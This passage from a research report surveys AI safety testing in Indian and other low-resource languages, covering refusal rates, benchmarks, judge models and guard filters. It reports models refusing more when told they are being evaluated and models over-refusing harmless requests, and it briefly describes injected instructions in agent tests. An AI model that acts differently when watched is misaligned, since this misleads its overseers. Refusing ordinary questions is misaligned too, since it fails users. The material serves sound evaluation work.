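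These shares probably understate how much carries over. The harmless requests in the African languages and in English came from different collections, so each subtraction also includes differences in topic and style. The PolyRefuse collection, which Wang and colleagues built and Ivanova extended, avoids this problem because it contains the same harmful and harmless requests translated into every language. The table also covers only layer 16, and the Bashkir result suggests that the best layer can vary by language.

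Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. As evidence, they report that a model represents the direct and local versions of a request almost identically. This shows that the model treats the two wordings alike, but not that it represents either as harmful. They also cite a Swahili request for help selling stolen goods, which Mistral agreed to. In the main text, they write that the model clearly understood and complied, but in the note beside the example they describe its understanding as limited.

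The researchers got better evidence by training a simple classifier to recognise harmful English requests from a model's activity. In Mistral, the classifier also tended to label the Swahili requests as harmful, even though the retained share was negative. This is what one would expect from a model that recognises harm but doesn't refuse, though the result covers only one language in one model.

To measure refusals, the researchers calculated the probability that a reply would be one of a list of stock phrases such as *Samahani* ("sorry" in Swahili). This probability averaged about 1%. They avoided judge models because they considered them unreliable in these languages, which is a reasonable worry. But they give no English figure for comparison, and their method can miss refusals that are worded differently. When asked in Swahili to help open a fake bank account, Llama replied that it was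 unable to open accounts. In a note on the example, the researchers count this reply as safe behaviour, but it might not match any phrase on the list.

Many of the other replies showed that the model hadn't understood the question. Qwen mistook a Twi question for Wolof and answered in French, and it answered an Amharic question in Chinese. Mistral produced strings of characters that aren't Amharic words. These replies were neither refusals nor dangerous advice.

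### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | Models | Languages with the least text | Translation of requests | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 commercial models | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | By people, with some errors | A reply with usable harmful content |
| Ivanova | One open model | Yoruba, Bashkir, Tajik | By machine, partly checked | Any reply that isn't a refusal |
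| Wang and colleagues | Several open models | Yoruba | By machine | Any reply that isn't a refusal |
| Oppong and colleagues | Three open models | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | By machine, corrected by native speakers | Low probability of a stock refusal |

The definition of failure matters most where models write badly. If a model answers a Tajik request with nonsense, Ivanova's method counts it as compliance, while Zhang and colleagues would exclude it as incoherent. The same replies could therefore give a failure rate near 90% by one method and near zero by the other.

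The judges may also be less reliable outside English. Two people graded 300 of the replies in the commercial-model study. Their average agreement with GPT-5.2 was 0.96 in English, 0.73 in Bengali and 0.74 in Javanese, where 1 is perfect agreement. These numbers are rough because each language had only 30 graded replies. Replacing the judge with a Claude model raised the failure rate of the least safe Grok configuration from 28.8% to 32.7%. That change is noticeable but small compared with the difference between English and Tajik in Ivanova's results.

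Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in the models and languages tested. Commercial models were trained on far more Bengali than a 14-billion-parameter model was on Bashkir, and their developers may have included Bengali in safety training. Nobody has separated the effect of the model from that of the language. Researchers could do this by running Qwen2.5-14B on MultiJail in Bengali and a commercial model on PolyRefuse in Tajik, then having the same people grade both sets of replies.

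The results are compatible with the idea that the better a model handles a language, the more its English safety training carries over to that language. If so, the training would carry over well to Bengali and poorly to Santali, but we still couldn't predict how well it would carry over to a language such as Odia in a particular model. Tests written for Indian languages, such as IndicSafe, measure that more directly.

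Zhang and colleagues tested the formula by hiding all the results for one language and predicting them from the other nine. Given one safe and one unsafe reply in the hidden language, the formula gave the safe one the higher probability 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could use such predictions to pick the riskiest prompts for a small Odia test. The predictions would be much less reliable for a language that a model handles very poorly, because none of the ten languages is like that.

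### Developers' results by language

Developers test safety in several languages before release and usually publish brief results. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives more detail than most. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of harmless ones. Differences were minimal between the seven languages tested, which were Hindi, Arabic, English, French, Korean, Mandarin and Russian.

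This is encouraging for Hindi, and over-refusal was also rare. But all seven languages have a great deal of text online, and the result comes from the developer's own test. It also applies only to Mythos Preview, not to Claude Opus 5 or Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor, and in September that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

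Google DeepMind's February 2026 report, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, has one line for safety in "multiple languages", which shows a change of 0.11% from Gemini 3 Pro on an automated test. A combined figure can hide a poor result in one language. If a model responds safely 98% of the time over seven equally tested languages, it could be at 98% in each, or at 100% in six and 86% in the seventh. A change from the previous model gives even less information because it leaves out that model's score. Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose report appears in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

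For the languages that only Sarvam and BharatGen claim to support, there is little to compare with the Hindi result for Claude.

### Training that improves transfer

Some English training carries over to other languages. Oppong and colleagues cite work by Dang and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2025) in which training on English preference data (pairs of replies marked to show which one people preferred) improved refusals in other languages. Such results come largely from literal translations and from languages with moderate or large amounts of text, so they don't establish that the method would work in Bodo.

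Shen and colleagues (2024), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, found that standard safety training often helped high-resource languages more than lower-resource ones. Better safety training in English may therefore make a model safer in every language and still widen the safety gap between English and Odia. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one attempt to close that gap, which moves safety-relevant layers between models.

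Training a model on more text in a language doesn't by itself make it safe. Developers made AfriqueQwen-8B by training an existing model further on African languages, without safety training. Native speakers found that it often complied with harmful requests even in English, and that in Twi it repeated itself and inserted Bible verses. Indian developers who adapt a foreign model to new languages should check that it still refuses the requests it refused before, in English as well as in the languages they add.

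Zhang and colleagues suggest training on the prompts with the largest gaps in each language but haven't tried it. Someone would first have to remove the mistranslations, which are overrepresented among those prompts. Otherwise the training could teach a model to refuse harmless Bengali questions, such as how to warm up a car.

The same risk applies to any set of refusal examples. A Hindi set that contains only harmful questions about poison could teach a model to refuse every question with *dawa* and *marne* in it, including the farmer's. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar words would make this less likely. A developer could then test the model on new pairs in Hindi, romanised Hindi and Bhojpuri. If the model refused more of the harmful requests in all three and still answered the harmless ones, the training would have carried over. If refusals of harmful requests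 rose only in Hindi, the developer would need to add examples in the other two.

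## How safety is tested in Indian languages

Safety test results in a low-resource language can depend as much on the test as on the model. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports another test of the same model, in which no more than 10.7% of replies were unsafe in Yoruba, Hindi, Bengali, Swahili or Tagalog.

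The two tests used different requests. The second also counted only replies that a classifier labelled unsafe, so it would not count a reply in meaningless Yoruba, which the first would count as compliance. Neither figure measures how often someone asking in Yoruba would get dangerous advice that works.

The second test began with 100 English requests, which the researchers translated by machine. They excluded 25 that turned out to measure capability instead of safety. For example, a model that doesn't know a book's text in Hindi can't reproduce it illegally, whether or not its safety training works. On the remaining 75 requests, Llama gave no unsafe replies in English and eight in Bengali. With so few requests, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of unsafe replies of up to about 4%.

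### What a valid test needs

A test is valid if it measures what people use it to show. Before a company claims that its assistant is safe in Telugu, it needs a test with:

- faithful requests, which ask for the same thing as the originals in words a Telugu speaker would use
- locally relevant harms, including those that an English-speaking author wouldn't think of
- a reliable judge, human or machine, that can tell a refusal from a harmful answer and both from nonsense
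- behaviour that matches real use, so that the model treats the test's messages as it would treat a customer's

A translated safety test can fail to test for the harm it was written to detect. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by several governments' AI safety institutes. In the Malay version, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. Another request was for the text of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, in breach of copyright. The Canadian team that graded the Cantonese replies pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so even a correct translation of that request would not test for a harm there.

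A test also needs harmless requests, such as the farmer's question about rat poison, to detect over-refusal.

### Translated, adapted and natively written tests

Mustafa and Wu sorted the 37 benchmarks in their survey by where the text came from. Apart from the eight that native speakers wrote entirely, two were pure translations from English, two were fully synthetic, and 25 combined several sources. The main approaches have different strengths:

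| Approach | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | MultiJail, 315 English requests in nine other languages | The same requests in every language, so scores are easy to compare | Covers only harms that the English authors thought of |
| Adapted | RabakBench, for the languages of Singapore | Local references and everyday speech, with results for each language | Needs several rounds of expensive human work |
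| Natively written | BengaliMoralBench, 3,000 items by 30 Bengali speakers | Situations that a translated test would miss | No matching items in other languages |

BengaliMoralBench includes questions about good manners during power cuts and about the difference between *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity. Translating an English ethics test would not have produced these questions. But the benchmark is based on the social norms of Bangladesh, so it may not suit Bengali speakers in the Indian state of West Bengal, which differs from Bangladesh in its laws, politics and religion.

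Tests written by native speakers can also cover some regions poorly. About two thirds of the people who wrote AraSafe, an Arabic safety test, came from Egypt, although contributors lived in eight countries. A Hindi test written entirely in Delhi could similarly miss problems specific to Bihar.

Tests in formal language can also make a model look safer than it is. According to Mustafa and Wu, IndoSafety found models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian but gave unsafe replies much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and two other regional languages. In India the closest equivalent would be everyday Hindi typed in Latin letters with English words mixed in. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in the survey, 18 do not account for dialects or code-mixing. Only three make either central to the test, and none of those was built for South Asia.

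One result in the survey suggests that local content matters a lot in safety tests. ChatGPT gave harmful replies 53% of the time on FLAMES, a Chinese test based partly on Chinese moral ideas, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese tests. The cultural content of FLAMES may explain only part of the difference, because its prompts also used more elaborate tricks.

Only five of the safety benchmarks systematically measure over-refusal. One, LinguaSafe, found that Claude gave fewer harmful replies in Arabic and Thai than in English but was more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous. If the test had measured only harmful replies, Claude would have appeared simply safer in Arabic and Thai than in English.

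The survey's scores are uncertain. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.43 as measured by κ (kappa), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.21 on how much of a benchmark's data is native. The survey then sharpened its definitions and revised the scores, but a small difference in score is still weak evidence that two benchmarks really differ.

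### IndicSafe and its requests

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) is the broadest safety test for Indian languages. Researchers who knew the region wrote its 500 prompts in English, on subjects such as caste, religious hatred, political rumours and false cures. Native speakers then translated them into 12 languages: Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Gujarati, Urdu, Kannada, Odia, Malayalam, Punjabi and Nepali. They were told to preserve the intent instead of translating word for word.

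The set covers harms that MultiJail leaves out, but its wording is translated from English, so it can't show how a Tamil speaker would phrase a caste insult without an English sentence to work from. Reviewers checked 720 translations and replaced 28, or about 4%. If the 5,280 unchecked translations were of the same quality, about 200 of them also needed replacing.

A quarter of the prompts are harmless, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Another 45 per language are deliberately ambiguous. The researchers sent everything in native script to ten models and collected 60,000 replies, which OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted into four groups. Some of the results, as percentages of each model's replies, were:

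| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 | 78.7 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 12.9 | 45.5 | 35.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.6 | 49.5 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

Grok-3 gave the fewest unsafe replies in one test, but Grok models had some of the highest failure rates when Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail. The two tests used different model versions, languages and requests, so neither supports a general ranking of models.

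The labels are hard to interpret because two of them overlap. The guide for human annotators includes clear and appropriate refusals under "safe" but also has a separate label for refusals, so both labels fit if Claude politely declines to explain how to kill someone. The share of "safe" replies is therefore a poor measure of safety, and the share of unsafe replies is a better one.

The unsafe label also seems to mix danger with poor quality, because it includes misleading answers. Only 4.6% of the replies from Qwen1.5-7B, a small older model, counted as safe. Even if all of these were replies to harmless questions, the model answered fewer than one in five harmless questions safely, so many of its "unsafe" replies were probably wrong rather than dangerous.

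### Why the 12.8% figure is misleading

The best-known result from IndicSafe is that the labels for a prompt matched across all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. A single different label, in Odia for example, counts as disagreement even if the other 11 languages match. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that changing the language changes the safety judgement in nearly 90% of cases.

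Suppose the label in each language independently matched a reference label 84.3% of the time. The chance that all 12 matched would be:

0.843¹² ≈ 0.129, or 12.9%

In this example, switching from the reference language to one other language would change the label about 16% of the time. Real labels aren't independent, since an obviously harmless question tends to get the same label in every language. But the example shows that 12.8% is compatible with fairly consistent behaviour. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report much higher consistency scores for individual models, from 58.0% for Mistral to 84.8% for Grok-3.

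Some of the disagreement also comes from the judge, GPT-4o. In a check of 3,000 replies, its labels had a κ of about 0.64 with those of human annotators. That implies agreement on about 76% of replies, if the annotators used the four labels in the same proportions as GPT-4o. Even if a model behaved identically in every language, a judge that was right 76% of the time, with independent errors in each language, would label the replies in all 12 languages correctly for only about 4% of prompts. Actual errors probably cluster on difficult prompts, which would reduce the effect.

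The overlapping labels add to the disagreement between languages. If GPT-4o labels a refusal "safe" in Hindi and "refusal" in Tamil, the labels differ even though the tested model did the same thing in both languages. The human annotators' agreement with each other (κ = 0.67) was barely higher than GPT-4o's agreement with them. Clearer labels might therefore help more than a better judge model.

Reply length could be another cause. The researchers limited every reply to 200 tokens, and by Shravan's counts Llama 3.1's tokenizer uses nearly 17 tokens for an average Odia word. At that rate, the Llama 3.1 model tested would reach the limit after about 12 words in Odia, compared with 75 in Hindi. Under the annotation guide, incomplete replies count as ambiguous, and ambiguous labels were unusually common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked that two multilingual tokenizers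 could represent all the text, but this doesn't rule out cut-off replies. Running the Odia prompts again with a longer limit would be an easy way to find out whether reply length was a cause.

In the paper's opening example, a model was asked whether Brahmins are superior to other castes. GPT-4o labelled the model's replies unsafe in English and Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that users could get around safety controls by switching languages, but on this prompt, switching from English to Odia may have produced a better answer.

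### What IndicSafe does show

One of the more reliable findings is that results vary by language. Hindi and Marathi generally had more safe replies, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous replies. The labels and the token limit make the size of the difference uncertain, but a company shouldn't rely on a Hindi score to judge safety in Odia.

Some models also refuse harmless questions. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, or 77 out of 125. The overlap between labels matters much less here, because refusing a harmless question, such as what the capital of Kerala is, isn't an "appropriate refusal" of unsafe content. This was the worst result for any model in any language, and Mistral-7B is a small model that may have understood little Punjabi. Most replies to harmless questions counted as safe. But a farmer would find an assistant that refused this often nearly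 useless, even though refusing this often would have raised its score on a test made up only of harmful requests.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

A well-written test can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English, using four open models: Gemma-3-27B, two Qwen models and Sarvam-M.

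Each model received 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in every language, all originally in English. Before each request, the researchers placed one of five short introductions. The plainest just told the model that it was a helpful assistant. The most explicit added that this was a formal safety evaluation and that unsafe replies would count as failures. The percentages of requests refused, averaged over the four models, were:

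| Language | Harmful, plain introduction | Harmful, told of test | Harmless, plain introduction | Harmless, told of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.8 | 88.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Hindi | 78.9 | 90.1 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| Bengali | 76.3 | 92.0 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Tamil | 70.0 | 85.8 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| Telugu | 74.9 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Kannada | 75.1 | 91.2 | 9.7 | 16.5 |

Telling the models about the test raised the refusal rate for harmful requests in every model and language, by an average of 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. It also hid a gap that appeared with the plain introduction, when the models refused harmful requests about three points less often in the Indian languages than in English. Once told about the test, they refused slightly more often in the Indian languages.

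Refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages rose from 6.9% to 11.3%. With the plain introduction, they were already about four times as common as in English. For someone with an ordinary question, that difference may matter more than a three-point gap in refusals of harmful requests.

The experiment doesn't prove that models recognise ordinary tests, because standard benchmarks don't label their prompts as tests and the experiment's explicit introduction comes close to an instruction to refuse. Changing the prompt alone can have large effects. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that a simple change to the prompt cut ChatGPT's unsafe replies outside English by 42%.

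Garg and colleagues made a subtler comparison to address this. They told the model in one introduction that its replies were being logged to improve the product, and in another that they were being logged so that a safety team could check them against usage policies. The refusal rate for harmful requests was 4.6 points higher with the second introduction. This is better evidence that the model reacts to being evaluated, although the mention of usage policies may also have prompted the model to follow them. Instructing the model to follow its policies, without mentioning logging or review, would help separate the two explanations.

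Earlier work on English has had mixed results. Garg and colleagues cite one study in which only five of 25 models complied noticeably more or less when they believed they were being observed. Another found that models which mentioned being tested mostly behaved much as usual. For now, testers should leave any sign of a test out of the prompt and compare the results with a sample of real conversations, if users have consented.

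### Two results that averages conceal

With the plain introduction, Gemma refused 91.5% of harmful requests in Telugu and 93.0% in Kannada, compared with 71.9% in English. This is an exception to the usual finding that models are less safe in low-resource languages, and the averages don't show it. Gemma also refused more harmless requests, 12.5% in Telugu and 14.5% in Kannada compared with 1.0% in English, so part of its apparent safety in these two languages is general caution. But the increase over English was larger in percentage points for harmful requests, which suggests that Gemma could still distinguish them from harmless ones.

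Sarvam-M, the only Indian model in the test, had the smallest average difference from English. It refused 82.4% of harmful requests in English and between 76.9% and 80.4% in the Indian languages. Sarvam publishes few refusal results, so this outside evidence is useful. But Sarvam-M was built from a French model that already had safety training, so its results may not apply to Sarvam's later models.

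Garg and colleagues also handled reply length more carefully than IndicSafe did, setting a separate token limit for each model and language. Even so, the limits cut off between 12% and 22% of the larger Qwen model's replies to harmful requests in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. That model also replied in another language to about one in ten harmful Hindi requests. The researchers kept all these replies in the results, so its figures are less certain than those for the other models.

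### The safety institutes' joint test

Governments have also tested models in Indian languages, though on a small scale. Several run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and these institutes belong to an international network. In February 2025, the Singapore AI Safety Institute announced the network's multilingual test in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Vij and colleagues published the detailed report almost a year later.

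The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, of which Telugu was the only Indian one. They chose up to 699 prompts per language about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. People and software translated the prompts from English, and native speakers checked the translations. A third model graded the replies, and then people graded them again.

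People judged an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the report doesn't show which model got which score. Scores in other languages were generally within about 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. Scores were lowest for protection against jailbreaks, with only about half the replies in Japanese, Korean and Swahili acceptable for at least one of the models. English didn't always score highest, and on privacy it was about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

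Vij and colleagues describe the method as the main purpose and the figures as indicative. The Telugu results show why they are only indicative. Some of the prompts were translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu. One asked whether a named pupil at a Japanese high school was Ainu, a member of an Indigenous people of Japan. A model garbled the pupil's name into the name of a "bank high school" and then declined to give private information. This refusal is weak evidence that the model would protect the privacy of someone in Andhra Pradesh.

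The replies had other problems:

- More than 75% of one model's replies to Telugu prompts were in English.
- Some replies were so hard to read that they could pass as safe.
- Many others counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question.

The test's definition required an acceptable reply to be relevant as well as safe, so unrelated text should have failed. The Telugu team suggests that a model that hasn't been thoroughly tested in the language should usually say it doesn't understand, but the two models rarely did. One native speaker graded all the Telugu replies, and nobody independently checked the grades.

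India wasn't among the participants listed in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' account of the testing exercise. Canada's institute did the Telugu work and had a Telugu speaker, but people in India would be better placed to choose harms that matter there.

### The next joint test: agents

The institutes' next exercise, in July 2025, kept Telugu and added Hindi. It tested agents, models that can use tools such as email or a bank account to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks the user asks for something harmful, while in others the request is innocent but a file the agent opens contains an instruction to steal data or money.

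The design fixes several faults of the earlier test. An agent fails if it refuses a harmless task outright, so refusing everything no longer earns a high score. Graders also record separately whether the output is in the right language, makes sense and contains invented details. Two models judge the output instead of one, although one supports only English, according to its developer.

The choice of harms changed less, because ten of the 158 tasks were new ones from Kenya and almost all the rest were adapted and translated by the institutes from existing public tests. A Hindi version of an American banking task would still not test for, for example, a fraud that depends on an Aadhaar number. The tools were simulated, which is sensible when a test involves sending money.

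*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of how the institutes shared the work, found no joint exercise published after this one. The results therefore describe models from 2025 or earlier. The prompts and procedures remain useful because others can run them on newer models.

### How far to trust a judge model

All of these tests rely on a model to grade at least some replies. Their agreement with human graders was:

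| Test | Judge | Language | Agreement with people | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicSafe | GPT-4o | All 12 | – | 0.64 |
| Garg and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | Hindi | 95.6% | 0.91 |
| Garg and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | Bengali | 93.4% | 0.87 |
| Garg and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | Tamil | 92.8% | 0.85 |
| Garg and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | Kannada | 94.1% | 0.88 |
| Garg and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | Telugu | 78.8% | 0.56 |
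| Institutes' joint test | Not named | Telugu | 85.0% | – |

The higher values from Garg and colleagues don't prove that Gemma is a better judge than GPT-4o. Gemma mostly had to decide whether a reply was a refusal, which is easier than choosing among IndicSafe's four overlapping labels. The native speakers could also see Gemma's label before they marked it right or wrong, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

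In Telugu, the reviewer disagreed with Gemma on 68 of 320 labels, and each time Gemma had recorded a refusal where the reviewer thought the model had complied. The true Telugu refusal rates could therefore be lower than the published ones, including Gemma-3's surprising 91.5%. But 46 of the 68 disagreements came from only four of the 16 requests in the check, so there is no reliable way to correct the rates for the other requests. The Kannada result is more certain because agreement with Gemma was high.

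A second judge model would not have revealed the problem, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna agreed with Gemma's labels almost as closely in Telugu (κ = 0.88) as in English (κ = 0.90). Two models can make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned from similar text. The reviewer could also have been wrong, since only one person checked each language. A few more Telugu speakers could grade the four disputed requests within hours, without seeing any labels.

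In the joint test, judge models often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. When asked in Telugu how to run a deepfake advertising campaign using a brand's spokesperson without permission, one model replied in English with step-by-step instructions and a short note on ethics, and the judge accepted the reply because of the note. This also happened in other languages, including English, so translating the reply accurately wouldn't have prevented it. Testers could give the judge examples of such replies and tell it to grade the instructions regardless of any warning.

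### Average and worst-language scores

Once the replies have grades, someone has to summarise them. The usual summary is an average over languages. Yong and colleagues show how much it can hide with older results from *All Languages Matter*, which scored models in ten languages. A higher score means fewer harmful replies:

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
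| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 81.7 | 62.6 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 89.7 | 83.0 | 78.1 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama-2 (Meta) | 85.4 | 63.5 | No score | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 36.8 | 18.4 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69.3 across languages but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. The best model can also depend on whether models are compared by their average or their lowest score. ChatGPT had the highest average, but PaLM-2's lowest score was better than ChatGPT's lowest. These models are long out of date, but a single summary score can hide the same kinds of differences in any table of results.

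Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the worst score as well as the average. This is a good rule for a company that promises a minimum standard in every language, but the worst score ignores languages that nobody tested. Llama-2 has no score for Bengali or Arabic, so its worst score comes from eight languages instead of ten. A developer could raise its worst score by dropping the lowest-scoring language from the test.

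The lowest score also tends to be too low because of chance. Suppose a model responds safely to exactly 90% of requests in each of ten languages, and a tester sends 100 requests in each. The lowest of the ten scores would typically be about 85%. The lowest-scoring language is also often the one with the poorest translations or the least reliable judge, so someone who speaks it should read a sample of the failures before a company acts on the score.

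For a service used only in Hindi and Bengali, the scores in those two languages are more useful than either summary. PaLM-2 did better than ChatGPT in both, and its lowest score, in Japanese, wouldn't affect those users. Buyers can make this comparison for the languages their users speak when developers publish each language's score and the number of requests it is based on.

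## Safety filters for languages other than English

Developers who can't count on a model to refuse harmful requests in Hindi or Bengali can add a guard model to block unsafe messages and replies. They don't need to retrain the assistant, so they can do this even if they rent a foreign model over the internet. But a guard can miss harmful requests, such as one for a lethal dose of poison, or block harmless ones, such as a farmer's question about rats.

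### How a guard labels a message

Some guards are small language models that write out a verdict. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at L3Cube Labs in Pune. The guard takes a numbered list of 23 kinds of harm, followed by the conversation, and replies with up to three fields: whether the user's message is safe, whether the assistant's reply is safe, and which kinds of harm it found.

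Other guards only calculate the probability that a message is harmful, and the operator chooses the threshold for blocking it. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) sets the threshold at 43% for a Bengali guard. The guard also holds back uncertain cases, where the most likely label has a probability of 55% or less. A stricter setting lowers the threshold to 35%, which catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

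Both designs normally apply a fixed definition of harm learned in training. Dynamic guards instead take the operator's rules as input along with the conversation, so a hospital and a bank can use the same guard with different rules.

### Recall, false alarms and F1

Recall is the share of harmful messages that a guard flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful. F1 combines two of these into one score:

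F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and its guard works better in English than in romanised Hindi:

| | English | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 8% |
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 198 | 792 |
| Precision | 31% | 8% |
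| F1, out of 100 | 46 | 15 |
| F1 if half the messages were harmful | 94 | 79 |

In romanised Hindi, the guard misses 20 more harmful messages than in English and stops 594 more harmless ones. Even in English, more than two thirds of the messages it flags are harmless, because harmless messages are much more common than harmful ones.

As the last row shows, published scores look better than this because tests usually contain a far larger share of harmful messages than a real service receives, which raises precision and therefore F1. A guard that flagged everything would get an F1 of 100 on a test made up only of harmful messages.

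### Languages the guards cover

The number of languages a guard supports varies widely, and Indian languages other than Hindi are often missing. The counts for Llama Guard 3 and DuoGuard come from a comparison by Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*:

| Guard | Languages | Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 8 | Not named in the comparison |
| DuoGuard | 29 | None in its starting data |
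| PolyGuard | 17 | Hindi |
| CultureGuard | 9 | Hindi |
| CREST | 100 | Trained on Hindi and Tamil, with transfer to others such as Bengali, Marathi and Assamese |
| IndicGuard | 11 | Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Urdu |

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another multilingual guard, warns that a high F1 in English can hide much lower scores in other languages. The software also doesn't stop operators from running a guard on a language its developers never claimed to support. A company that needs a filter in Odia, which IndicGuard does not cover, has three ways to get one.

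### Translating messages into English

The simplest way to filter messages in other languages is to translate them into English and use an English guard. Lemofouet and colleagues describe favourable results for low-resource languages, and Bansal and Mishra provide some evidence for Indian ones. Bansal and Mishra tested guards on a set of requests called IndicSafe. The larger version of their guard, CREST, scored an F1 of 81.8 on the requests in Indian languages and 84.9 on English translations of them.

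WalledGuard, an English-only guard of similar size, scored 88.1 on the translations. PolyGuard scored 91.4. On this test, translating the text and using an English guard worked better than using CREST on the original.

The comparison probably overstates how well translation works. If this is an early version of Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's IndicSafe, which seems likely, the requests were first written in English, and translating them back is easier than translating requests that people wrote in Tamil. The scores also don't show how often the guards flagged harmless requests.

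When messages are translated into English before filtering, the translator could render *dawa* as "drug" and make a question about medicine look suspicious, or turn a caste insult into a neutral caste name and hide the abuse. Translation also delays every message, and a Hindi translator may not recognise Hindi written in Latin letters.

### Training on a few languages

Bansal and Mishra, who work at the company Repello AI, trained CREST on 13 languages and rely on transfer for the rest. They chose the languages in four steps:

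1. They translated the MultiJail requests into 100 languages.
2. They ran the translations through XLM-R, an older model that had already learned from text in those languages, and averaged its internal vectors for each language.
3. They sorted the 100 averages into eight groups of similar languages.
4. They picked one or two languages with plenty of text from each group.

They then machine-translated an English safety dataset with about 30,000 training examples into the other 12 languages and trained XLM-R to label the examples as safe or unsafe. The larger version has about 0.56 billion parameters, so it could run on a phone or laptop.

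Averaged over six translated tests, this version of CREST had an F1 score of 86.3 in English, 85.6 in Marathi and 83.9 in Hausa, though its training data included no Marathi or Hausa examples. In a separate experiment, training on Assamese gave a score of 84.7 in Assamese, while training only on Hindi gave 83.9 in Assamese. For Sindhi, training on Hindi gave a slightly higher score than training on Sindhi.

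Grouping the languages carefully may matter less than the method implies. A guard trained only on Hindi scored 86.3 on six Indian languages, but one trained only on Chinese, which is in a different group, scored 82.7. Most of the transfer seems to come from XLM-R's earlier training.

These scores also measure missed harm better than false alarms. CREST scored 93.3 on MultiJail, in which nearly all the requests are meant to be harmful. It scored 69.8 on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. A filter that flagged all 450 prompts would score 61.5. XSTest's harmless prompts are similar to the farmer's question about rat poison, so this is a poor result for people who ask such questions.

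Nearly all the non-English test text was machine-translated, like the training text. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of naturally written text about cultural harms, the larger version of CREST scored only 56.8, while the smaller one scored 69.4. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this weaker result illustrates the limits of translated data.

### Building data for Indian languages

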